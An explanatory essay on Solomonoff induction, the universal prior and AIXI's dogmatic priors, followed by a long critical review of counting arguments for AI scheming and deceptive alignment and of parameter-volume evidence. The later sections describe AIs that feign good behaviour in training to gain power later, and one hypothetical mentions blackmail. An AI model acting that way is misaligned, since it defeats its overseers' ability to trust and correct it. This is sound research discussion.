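After we see x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). For example, suppose there are only three hypotheses: the data are all 1s (weight 1/2), alternate between 1 and 0 starting with 1 (weight 1/4), or are fair coin tosses (weight 1/4).

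| Data so far | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 11 | 94% |
| 111 | 97% |

The second 1 rules out the alternating sequence, and each further 1 halves the probability that the coin hypothesis gave to the data.

The universal prior gives each computable hypothesis i the weight w(i) = 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for i. By the Kraft inequality, these weights add up to at most 1.

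### The guarantee

As before, we measure a predictor's loss on a symbol by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that symbol. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the average's total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x). One of the terms in ξ(x) is w(i)μᵢ(x), and none of the others is negative. So ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x), and therefore

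−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i), which is K(i) bits for the universal prior. This holds for every hypothesis and every string, whatever the string's length or source. The Occam bound needs independent examples and can fail with probability δ, but this bound has neither limitation because its proof involves no sampling. Over a million symbols, the mixture with the universal prior loses at most 0.001 bits per symbol more than a 1,000-bit hypothesis.

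Suppose hypothesis i predicts a sequence perfectly, and we always guess the symbol with the higher probability under the universal prior. When we make a mistake, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability that the prior assigns to the sequence so far. That probability never falls below 2^-K(i), the prior weight of hypothesis i, so we make at most K(i) mistakes. Legg's standard for learning a sequence allowed any finite number of mistakes, so this bound is much stronger.

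The bound doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) calculates that after n 1s in a row, the universal prior gives the next bit a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) of being 0, up to a constant factor. This probability is usually tiny, but it is larger when n has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, the prior gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise after 2^20 days than after a typical number of days of similar size. Because the bound limits the total error, such peaks must be rare or small.

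Sometimes the early data contain most of the information about what follows. Hutter imagines a sequence of identical images, each taking a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is about a million, but a separate bound on errors after the first image is only a small constant.

Giving every hypothesis a positive weight also solves a problem with Laplace's rule. Suppose each raven has the same unknown chance of being black, and we initially treat all values of that chance as equally likely. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are also black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next 1,000 are all black is about 50%, and the probability falls to zero as k grows. However many black ravens we see, the probability that all ravens are black stays at zero, because that hypothesis started with no weight. Under the universal prior,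 that hypothesis starts with a positive weight, and the probability that every later raven is black approaches 1 as we see more black ravens.

### Why no computer can do it

By the diagonal argument, no computable predictor has this guarantee against all computable predictors, so the average of all computable hypotheses is not computable.

No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, because no program can determine which programs will always give an answer. Levin added hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, through ever better estimates that never exceed the true value. These probabilities may add up to less than 1 because the machine may stop printing. A program can list this larger class. The weighted average of its members, ξ, also belongs to the class, so a program can approximate ξ(x) from below.

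Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument still applies. The predicted probability that 1 follows x is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and as the approximations of both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down. Suppose we could approximate the predictions from below. We could then write 1s until the approximation showed that another 1 had a probability above one half, write a 0 instead, and repeat. Each wait would end, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the universal prior learns it. The result would be a computable sequence on which the universal prior is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee.

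So a program can calculate a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right prediction, but it can't calculate how close the latest guess is. To predict anything, we have to stop at some point. If a program sets the stopping point, the result is a computable predictor, which no longer has the guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

The inequality holds for any list of hypotheses, so a narrower guarantee is still possible. For example, we could run every program of at most 30 bits for a billion steps per symbol, treating a program that gives no answer as predicting 50%. The loss of the weighted average of these programs exceeds that of each program by at most −log₂ of the program's weight. The computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about two seconds per symbol to run them all, but about 80 trillion years per symbol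 if we included programs of up to 100 bits. The diagonal argument shows only that such an average can't come with this guarantee against every program outside its list.

### Weighting as a way of counting programs

We can arrive at the same prior by counting. Suppose we toss a coin n times and give the results to the reference machine as a program. The machine reads until the program ends and ignores the remaining bits. Of the 2^n possible strings, 2^(n−k) begin with a given self-delimiting program of k bits, a fraction of 2^(−k). A shorter program gets more weight because it leaves more bits free, so more strings begin with it.

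Let m(x) be the total weight of all programs that print x and halt. The shortest one contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. It could be much larger if x also had an enormous number of long programs, but the coding theorem rules this out:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

If 2^40 programs of 100 bits print x, their total weight is 2^(−60), so some program of about 60 bits also prints it.

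To prove this, we run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight we have found for each output. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, 2^(−k), we assign x a new codeword of k + 1 bits. Even if we assign one for every power up to the final total, the codewords for x use a share of at most

2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + 2^(−k−3) + … = 2^(−k),

where 2^(−k) is now the largest power reached. That is at most m(x). The shares for all outputs therefore add up to at most 1, and a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. We can even choose its codewords as we go along. The shortest codeword for x is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ m(x). A fixed program can repeat the whole search and stop when it assigns a given codeword, so this codeword and the fixed program together describe x. Bédard calls the search a "massive computation", but its running time adds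 nothing to the length of the description.

About 2^(n−K(x)) of the 2^n strings therefore make the machine print x. The number is somewhat smaller if programs must use all n bits. Gács proves that the logarithm of this smaller number is n − K(x,n), up to a constant, where K(x,n) is the complexity of x and n together. For n = 1,000, the requirement can lower the exponent by about 17 bits.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight but can double the number of programs that produce x. Ruffini is therefore wrong to infer from a similar count that each extra bit beyond K(x) halves the probability that a program of that length produced x. Gács's formula implies that programs 1,000 bits longer than necessary have at least about a hundred-thousandth of the total weight for x, up to a constant factor, whereas Ruffini's would give them 2^(−1000).

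### Counting programs and counting behaviours

If one behaviour has complexity 50 and another has complexity 80, counting behaviours gives them equal weight. Counting programs of n bits gives the first about 2^30, or a billion, times as much weight, because about 2^(n−50) programs produce it and about 2^(n−80) produce the second. The toy machine with 9-bit programs was an extreme case, since 257 of its 512 programs produced a single behaviour.

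Even with this weighting, a random program need not be likely to have a simple behaviour. There can be up to about 2^30 times as many behaviours of complexity 80 as of complexity 50, which would cancel the difference in weight. For the mind that answers yes or no in 1,000 situations, if 20 bits can make the machine use the next 1,000 bits as a look-up table, then about one random program in a million starts with those 20 bits, and all 2^1000 tables are then equally likely. If "always answer yes" also takes 20 bits, this one behaviour is about as likely as all the patternless behaviours together.

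The universal prior makes a simple behaviour far more probable than any particular complex one, but not necessarily more probable than all complex ones combined. To make predictions, we compare only the behaviours that fit the data. After 900 answers of yes, "always answer yes" still has its full weight, while only one in 2^900 tables still fits. Even if the simple behaviour had started with a billion times less weight, it would still dominate the prediction.

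### No free lunch

If we count behaviours instead, the no-free-lunch theorems show that every method of guessing unknown answers does equally well on average. Suppose we know the right answers in 900 of the 1,000 situations and have to guess the other 100. Then 2^100 behaviours fit what we know, and exactly half of them answer yes in each remaining situation. Averaged over these behaviours, every method of guessing gets 50 answers wrong, even if all 900 known answers were yes. With more than two possible answers, the average error rate is still that of random guessing.

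These theorems, which people often cite to argue that there can be no general-purpose learning algorithm, assume that all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object to this assumption in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Under it, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Hutter adds that the universal prior also starts from equal weights, but assigns them to programs rather than behaviours. Running the programs on a universal machine makes some behaviours much more likely than others.

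Lattimore and Hutter prove that when yes-or-no problems are drawn from the universal prior, some algorithm has an average error rate below one half. The result holds when there are many inputs and all but a fixed number have known labels. The algorithm predicts 1 if all the known labels are 1. Otherwise it ignores them and gives whichever constant answer does better on average. It beats random guessing because the problem whose answer is always 1 has a fixed positive weight, while the total weight of the other problems that match the known labels shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows.

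They call this result "extremely weak", and it gives no useful estimate of the advantage. The universal prior also includes the look-up tables, which nothing can predict. Unequal weights alone don't guarantee an advantage, since Schumacher and colleagues found some in 2001 for which all algorithms still do equally well.

A second theorem is more useful and doesn't depend on a probability distribution over problems. The algorithm chooses the simplest rule that fits the known labels. If the true rule f has complexity K(f) and we know the labels for a small fraction θ of n inputs, the error rate on the rest is at most about

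2K(f) / (nθ),

apart from some constants, provided that the set of inputs is itself simple. For a 1,000-bit rule and a million inputs, of which 100,000 have labels, this is about 2%.

The selection of labelled inputs must also be irregular. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, the right answer is the first bit, and only the eight strings that start with 0 are labelled. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always answer 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings. Choosing the labelled inputs by coin tosses almost always avoids this problem.

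Like the Occam bound, this theorem holds whether or not the world is simple, but it is useful only when the true rule is simple. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that favouring simplicity is a bias, but call it universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. No program can always find the simplest rule, so any algorithm we could run has to use a narrower measure of simplicity.

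### Which machine?

Hutter can call the prior universal because changing the machine changes each K(i) by at most a constant. If this constant is 300 bits, the bound on the total loss rises by at most 300 bits, which hardly matters over a billion symbols. But the bound then guarantees very little about the first 300 symbols. Another machine could easily reverse the order of the behaviours of complexity 50 and 80, and the second would then have more programs than the first.

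Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests putting everything we already know, including all of science, in front of the new data. The combined sequence is long, so the choice among reasonable machines should matter much less. This works if nobody chose the machine with the data in mind. But some machines give a very short program to the hypothesis that the world follows every known law until tomorrow and then changes. Past data can't lower this hypothesis's weight relative to the hypothesis that the laws will continue, because both fit that data perfectly. Tomorrow's data would refute it, but a machine could give short programs to many such hypotheses with different dates. To exclude these machines, we have to define "reasonable".

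Markus Müller tried to do this without choosing a machine by hand. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely. He then looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists.

Sterkenburg adds that even with unlimited data, the predictions of two universal priors need not converge on every sequence. They almost certainly converge if a computable hypothesis generates the data. But the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out in 2023 that this doesn't help anyone who uses computable approximations, since two of these may never agree. So defenders of Solomonoff's method can't use convergence to answer the objection about machines and also use approximation to answer the objection that the method isn't computable.

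### An ideal agent that never explores

A bad choice of universal machine can permanently impair an agent that chooses actions. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments, and that prior depends on the machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad.

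Suppose there are two slot machines, one that pays 0.2 per play on average and another that pays 0.9. We choose the policy "always play the first machine" and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment never gives any reward again. We then build a new prior that gives this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight 0.005.

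The agent now assigns a 99% chance to losing all future reward if it tries the second machine. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so trying it has an expected value of less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps playing the first machine as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions about the first machine, so nothing the agent sees while playing it changes their relative weights.

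Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The new reference machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one. For a predictor, that would mean about 7 extra bits of loss in total, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the observation that would correct its mistake. Running the new machine on the ordinary one takes more extra bits as the policy gets more complex. Requiring short translations both ways would therefore exclude dogmatic priors for complicated policies but allow them for simple ones such as "do nothing".

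The indifference prior is another example, and it applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse. All patterns of reversal have the same weight, so every action has the same expected result and the agent has no reason to prefer any policy. The machine has no program of m bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

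These priors also undermine two claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its own prior and the one in the definition use the same machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is an environment where, once the two act differently, the original policy is rewarded forever and the rival gets nothing.

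This damage is limited. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts sequences well, because threats about later rewards can't affect it. AIXI can also learn to act optimally in some environments where no mistake is permanent, if it looks further and further ahead. Adding exploration helps more generally, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true.

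But exploring can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum on any machine. To achieve this, it must take actions it considers very likely to turn out extremely badly. The standard it meets is also questionable, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

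### Does simplicity do any of the work?

Supporters of the universal prior often say it mathematically justifies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg objects that the guarantee depends on giving every hypothesis a positive weight, and doesn't require giving simple hypotheses more weight. In the proof of the loss bound, w(i) can be any positive number, so we could swap the weights of a short hypothesis and a long one and the proof would still hold, as with the Occam bound.

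Hutter has a partial reply. If a program can calculate some other weights w′, those weights give a code for the hypotheses, so K(i) is at most −log₂ w′(i) plus the length of the program and a constant. No computable weights can therefore exceed the universal prior's weights by ever larger factors on infinitely many complex hypotheses. If the program has 500 bits, the universal prior's bound is at most about 500 bits worse for any hypothesis, and it may be far better for some.

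I think this reply supports the universal prior as a choice of weights, but doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight above 1/1,000, whichever ones we choose. If a short program calculates the weights, those hypotheses have short descriptions, because we can identify them by their place in the list. A preference for short descriptions is therefore hard to avoid in any method that gives every hypothesis some weight, but a different program could give high weights to a different set.

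Solomonoff considered his method a "gold standard" for practical methods, and Hutter mentions standard compression software as a rough approximation to it. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard gives much guidance, because for any computable predictor we can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method. The advice to approximate that method then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. We need assumptions about the data to say which approximation is better.

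Sterkenburg makes the same point about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which Boolean function it computed. Functions that compressed well came up much more often, with probabilities that roughly halved for each extra bit of compressed length. Counting parameter settings, like counting other kinds of programs, therefore gives a different answer from counting behaviours. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's method and hoped it might help explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little. The useful question is which kinds of data suit this particular preference, and a theory that treats all universal machines alike can't answer it.

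### What only one of the two methods can prove

With equal weights on behaviours, all predictors have the same average error rate, so counting can't show that one is better than another. The universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, defines a single predictor that does nearly as well as each computable hypothesis on every sequence. Without a length limit there are infinitely many programs, and counting alone can't give "most programs" a meaning. The prior can, by using the probability that a program generated by coin tosses has a given property.

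Counting limits what any predictor can achieve, including one based on the universal prior. There are 2^1000 sequences that consist of 1,000 arbitrary bits followed only by zeros. At each of the first 1,000 positions, half of the sequences that fit the data so far continue with 0 and half with 1, so every predictor, computable or not, makes at least 500 errors on average over the whole set. Each sequence has a complexity of at most about 1,020 plus a constant, so the universal prior's limit of K(i) mistakes is only about twice this unavoidable average.

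Counting can also prove claims about proportions that hold on every machine, such as the earlier result that few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. Shares under the universal prior, however, depend on the choice of machine. For any behaviour we name, we can build a universal machine that produces it whenever a program's first bit is 0, so at least half of all programs on that machine produce it.

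## Does a larger number of bad goals make a bad goal likely?

The share of programs that have some property depends on how we weight the programs, and training an AI system weights them in its own way. Some writers on AI safety nevertheless predict the result of training by counting goals. They argue that a trained AI will probably have a bad goal, because it could do well in training with any of a huge number of bad goals but with only a few good ones.

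### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* for what he calls schemers, AIs that perform well in training because they expect this to give them, or other AIs, more power later. A schemer has to know that it is in training and what training rewards. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode (the period whose results training pushes it to improve), and it has to conclude that earning reward now will serve that goal.

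One of his examples is a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins during the episode. Several kinds of model would do this well:

| Kind of model | Goal | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Coins are its goal |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that almost always goes with coins | Pursuing it brings in the coins too |
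| Schemer | Paperclips, staples or happiness, over all time | Good behaviour now brings power later |

The first three kinds need fairly specific goals, while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. So schemers outnumber the other models that get high reward, and training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it treats training as if it were equally likely to produce each individual model. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday. In a version he later gave in reply to critics, Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one. Our guess depends on whether we spread our uncertainty over restaurants or over cuisines:

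| Cuisine | Each restaurant equally likely | Each cuisine equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91% | 33% |
| Mexican | 9% | 33% |
| Indian | 0.1% | 33% |

If we don't know what Bob likes, the number of restaurants matters somewhat, but it doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument is similar. He argues that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. He wouldn't say the same of a model that earns reward because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25% that using standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme produces schemers, and he says this number comes from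 his gut.

Both versions count a goal only if scheming would serve it. A model gains nothing by scheming if training will change its goal anyway, or if nothing that pursues that goal is likely to gain power later. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether good behaviour in training would protect a model's goal. If it wouldn't, the paperclip and staple goals no longer produce schemers, and most goals drop out of the count.

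### Three ways to follow instructions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has a version of the counting argument based on program length. His 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model that behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to its own knowledge of what the developers want. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and behaves well for strategic reasons, like a schemer. The talk illustrates these with three followers of the Bible: Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says; and Blaise Pascal, who wants to stay out of hell.

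One argument in the talk depends on the order in which a model learns things rather than on a count of goals. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the goal, such as moving right in a video game where the coin is always on the right. Improving these substitutes soon brings little extra reward, while learning about the world still brings a lot. Hubinger therefore expects a model to understand its training before its built-in goal is accurate, which makes internal alignment unlikely.

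Carlsmith explains that Hubinger, in his other argument, measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. Among programs of a given length, a shorter algorithm leaves more bits free, so more programs carry it out.

### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits the training data but fails on new cases) can do almost anything on the new cases. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

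They test this on an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on the remaining problems was too small for their software to calculate. A calculation with logarithms gives about one in 10^(185 million), but the trained networks still generalised.

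In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, provided that the training settings are adjusted for width. A counting argument would imply that they generalise worse, because they can compute more functions.

Networks can also fit their training data without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks with an extra reward for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks got almost everything right on the training data but stayed below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained normally on the same task reached 98.5% on new data, although their path through parameter space passed close to many of the bad solutions.

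Carlsmith replied that before seeing the evidence, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. Suppose Bob went golfing last weekend, although his city has far more cinemas than golf courses. We were wrong if we expected him to see a film because there are more cinemas, but we learn little from that mistake about where he eats.

Carlsmith added that the success of neural networks counts against scheming only if someone can identify a feature that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Schemers don't lack consistent behaviour on old and new data, because they pursue the same goal on both. Simplicity is another candidate, but schemers may have simpler goals than other models.

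### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things in their overfitting example. They gave every function equal weight, whereas he counts programs or parameter settings, and many more of those produce a simple function than a complex one.

We can check this with a toy machine. Suppose that if a program starts with a certain 100 bits, the machine uses the rest of the program as a table of sums. Suppose also that a program for addition takes 1,000 bits and that the machine ignores any bits after it. Each sum is one of 19,999, which makes about 14.3 bits of information. A random table therefore has the right answers to all 992 training problems with probability 2^(−14,173). Including the 100 bits that select the table, programs of this kind that fit the training data make up

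2^(−100) × 2^(−14,173) = 2^(−14,273)

of all programs. That figure covers every possible way of answering the other 99,999,008 problems. There are 10^430,096,561 of these ways, but each one needs its own bits in the table, and the two effects cancel. Programs that start with the addition program have a share of 2^(−1000). So a random program that fits the data is about 2^13,273 times as likely to add as to look up its answers in a table.

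With a training set of 60 problems, the tables would outnumber the programs that generalise, because they would need only about 860 correct bits beyond the first 100. The count over programs therefore predicts overfitting when there are few examples and generalisation when there are many, roughly as one would hope. The count is also a reply to a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which overfitting is simple because a network could give the same answer to every new problem, since such a network still has to store 14,173 bits of training answers.

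The correction removes the false prediction, but it doesn't show that a count over programs favours schemers. Belrose also denies that Kolmogorov complexity is the right formalism for neural networks. Other critics said that whether more parameter settings produce schemers than saints is an empirical question, and asked for evidence. Hubinger agreed that he has no conclusive argument that deception is likely. He thinks the formalism helps to avoid mistakes in counting, but the conclusion still depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

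Critics also objected to a remark in his talk that there is only one model of the Jesus kind. They pointed out that many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, we can rearrange the units in 1,000! ways, about 10^2568, without changing what the network computes. This particular symmetry doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the number of saints and the number of schemers by the same factor.

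### How many bits does a good goal take?

A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two forms of the same argument. A program that contains the text "the goal is helpfulness" needs more fixed bits than one that contains only "the goal is" and takes whatever happens to be in memory as its goal. The shorter program can end up with any of many goals.

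To see what this argument needs, let g be the number of bits it takes to specify a good goal. Let d be the number of extra bits a program needs for scheming, beyond what any capable planner already has. Finally, let f be the share of random goals that would motivate scheming. If training picked at random among the programs that do well, the odds of a schemer against a model with the good goal would be

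f × 2^(g − d).

For f = 1/2, this gives:

| Bits for a good goal, g | Extra bits for scheming, d | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2^899 to 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 512 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 to 2^81 |

The length g is measured inside a program that already contains a detailed model of the world, so g may be small even if human values take many pages to write down. Hubinger's corrigible model only has to point to where that knowledge is stored, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one of a million concepts. A simple pointer could therefore be nearly as short as a random goal.

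The value of d is just as uncertain. The commenter who compared the two arguments thinks it is small, because a powerful AI will already be able to plan and deceive, and so needs few extra bits to use these abilities for a goal of its own. But a schemer also has to represent what training rewards, and then reason from its own goal to the decision to pursue that reward, a step that a training saint can skip. Nobody has measured either number, and an error of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

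Code length also doesn't measure running time. A schemer has to keep working out how its good behaviour serves its real goal, which takes computation that could be put to better use. Carlsmith thinks training may well favour a model that doesn't need this extra computation, even at some disadvantage in other respects, and calls this a key source of hope.

### Does an AI have a goal that we can count?

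The formula assumes that a program stores its goal separately, so that we could change the goal and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Belrose and Pope disagree. They think a trained network has many habits that different situations trigger, and that we summarise the resulting behaviour when we talk about its goal. A general planner that can serve any goal is inefficient, so they expect training to produce something more specialised.

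Even if we know a system's explicit objective, we may not know much about what it will do. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for N operation plans, estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. If N were enormous, the planner would find plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't be scheming, as blackmailing the administrators would be.

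Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows that the flight will take him. If AIs plan that deliberately, he thinks it is fair to ask what their goals are. He also expects the goals of real models to be "messy" and tangled with their abilities, which makes it less likely that training could turn a model into a schemer just by replacing its goal. Belrose and Pope don't deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The disagreement matters for the count because if goals and abilities are tangled, g and d don't exist as separate numbers, and we would have to count whole networks by how they behave.

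### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope's other objection is that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people design them to land on each face equally often. But if we apply it to the angles at which a die might come to rest, it predicts that dice often balance on a corner, and if we apply it to the two possibilities "it happens" and "it doesn't", it gives every event a probability of 50%.

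Critics made the same point in 2026 with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. If we pick two random points on the circle, the probability is 1/3. With one corner of the triangle at the first point, the chord is longer than a side only when the second point falls on the third of the circle opposite that corner. If we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

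"A random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how to draw the chord, and the critics argue that the same is true of "a random goal". We could choose at random among sentences, programs, parameter settings or scoring rules, and each method would give different shares of good and bad goals.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the exact share doesn't matter. Almost any measure makes friendly goals rare, unless someone builds detailed information about human interests into it. Bertrand's circle shows that this is possible. Very long chords are rare under all three methods:

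| How we draw the chord | Longer than a side of the triangle | Longer than 99.99% of the diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle | 33% | 0.9% |
| Random point on a random radius | 50% | 1.4% |
| Random midpoint | 25% | 0.02% |

The probability of drawing one of these chords still differs by a factor of about 70 across the three methods. All three draw the chord without aiming, while someone who marks the centre and aims for it will produce long chords nearly every time. Training is also aimed, using a great deal of information about what people want, including the text they have written and their ratings of the model's answers. The reply's measures leave out this kind of detailed information.

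Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to creationist calculations that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Those calculations assume that all the parts came together at once at random, but evolution modifies what already exists. For example, the proteins with which we see red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges says AI developers similarly start from existing systems and human data, so we can infer little about what they will build from the size of the space of possible minds. One of the critics who use Bertrand's paradox makes a related point: most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

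These comparisons are convincing against anyone who treats training as a random draw. They are weaker against the argument about schemers, which considers only models that do well in training. Evolution favours legs because they help an animal survive, but a schemer and a saint get the same reward in training, so selection for reward favours neither. If training produces saints more often than schemers, something other than reward must explain why.

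### Measuring how much of parameter space a network takes up

For neural networks, the relevant quantity may be the number of parameter settings that produce each behaviour. A network starts with random parameters, so this number can naturally be defined as the probability that a network with random parameters behaves in a given way. Researchers have tested whether this probability predicts which behaviours training produces.

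The simplest test is to sample networks at random instead of training them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew random parameters repeatedly until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues presented evidence that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as random sampling would. In 2025 they found that random parameters are more likely to produce functions that compress well, which suggests why networks sampled this way generalise.

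Random sampling is impossible for larger networks, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability from the network that training found. They start at its parameters and move in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original predictions by more than 0.01 nats on average. They repeat this for at least 100 directions and use the distances to work out the size of the surrounding region, giving more weight to points that are more likely under the initial random distribution.

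The region's volume is hard to estimate mainly because the space has so many dimensions. In a space with n dimensions, a direction in which the region extends a distance r contributes in proportion to r^n. One of Scherlis and Belrose's networks has 3.4 million parameters, so a direction in which the region extends just 1% further contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. A few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, and correct for this in the calculation. Their estimates still tend to be too low, by an unknown amount.

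They tested three networks: a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 parameters, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, they estimated that a network with random parameters would behave like the trained model with a probability of about one in 10^(360 million), or 2^(−1.2 billion). Tossing coins would be more likely to produce the model's file, which has about a billion bits (32 for each of its 31 million parameters). The estimate may be too low, and training may have moved the parameters to values that are very improbable under the initial distribution. Either way, two natural ways of counting settings of the same network differ by a factor of about 2^(200 million).

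Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained a poisoned version of the image classifier, which learned the training images but did badly on new ones. For much of training, the region around the poisoned network was larger than the one around the normal network. It became smaller at around 30,000 steps, at about the same time as the loss on the validation images diverged strongly from the loss on the separate images for which training rewarded wrong answers, and it was still smaller at the end of training. The difference in size was visible even on training images for which the two networks gave indistinguishable answers.

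This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to the space they occupy. They think the strongest version, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and fit, is probably false for real networks. If a weaker version is true, counting parameter settings has some predictive value. Belrose co-wrote both this paper and the essay against counting arguments. The two are compatible, since the essay's objection is to assuming equal probabilities without evidence, and the paper is an attempt to find evidence of the actual probabilities.

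Even for overfitting, the measurements don't give the total volume of bad solutions. They give the size of the region around one network of each kind, but the total volume is the size of a typical region multiplied by the number of such regions. If the regions around poisoned networks are a million times smaller but a billion times more numerous, poisoned networks still take up more space. Random sampling avoids this problem for small networks because it covers the whole space at once, but nobody has counted the regions for large networks.

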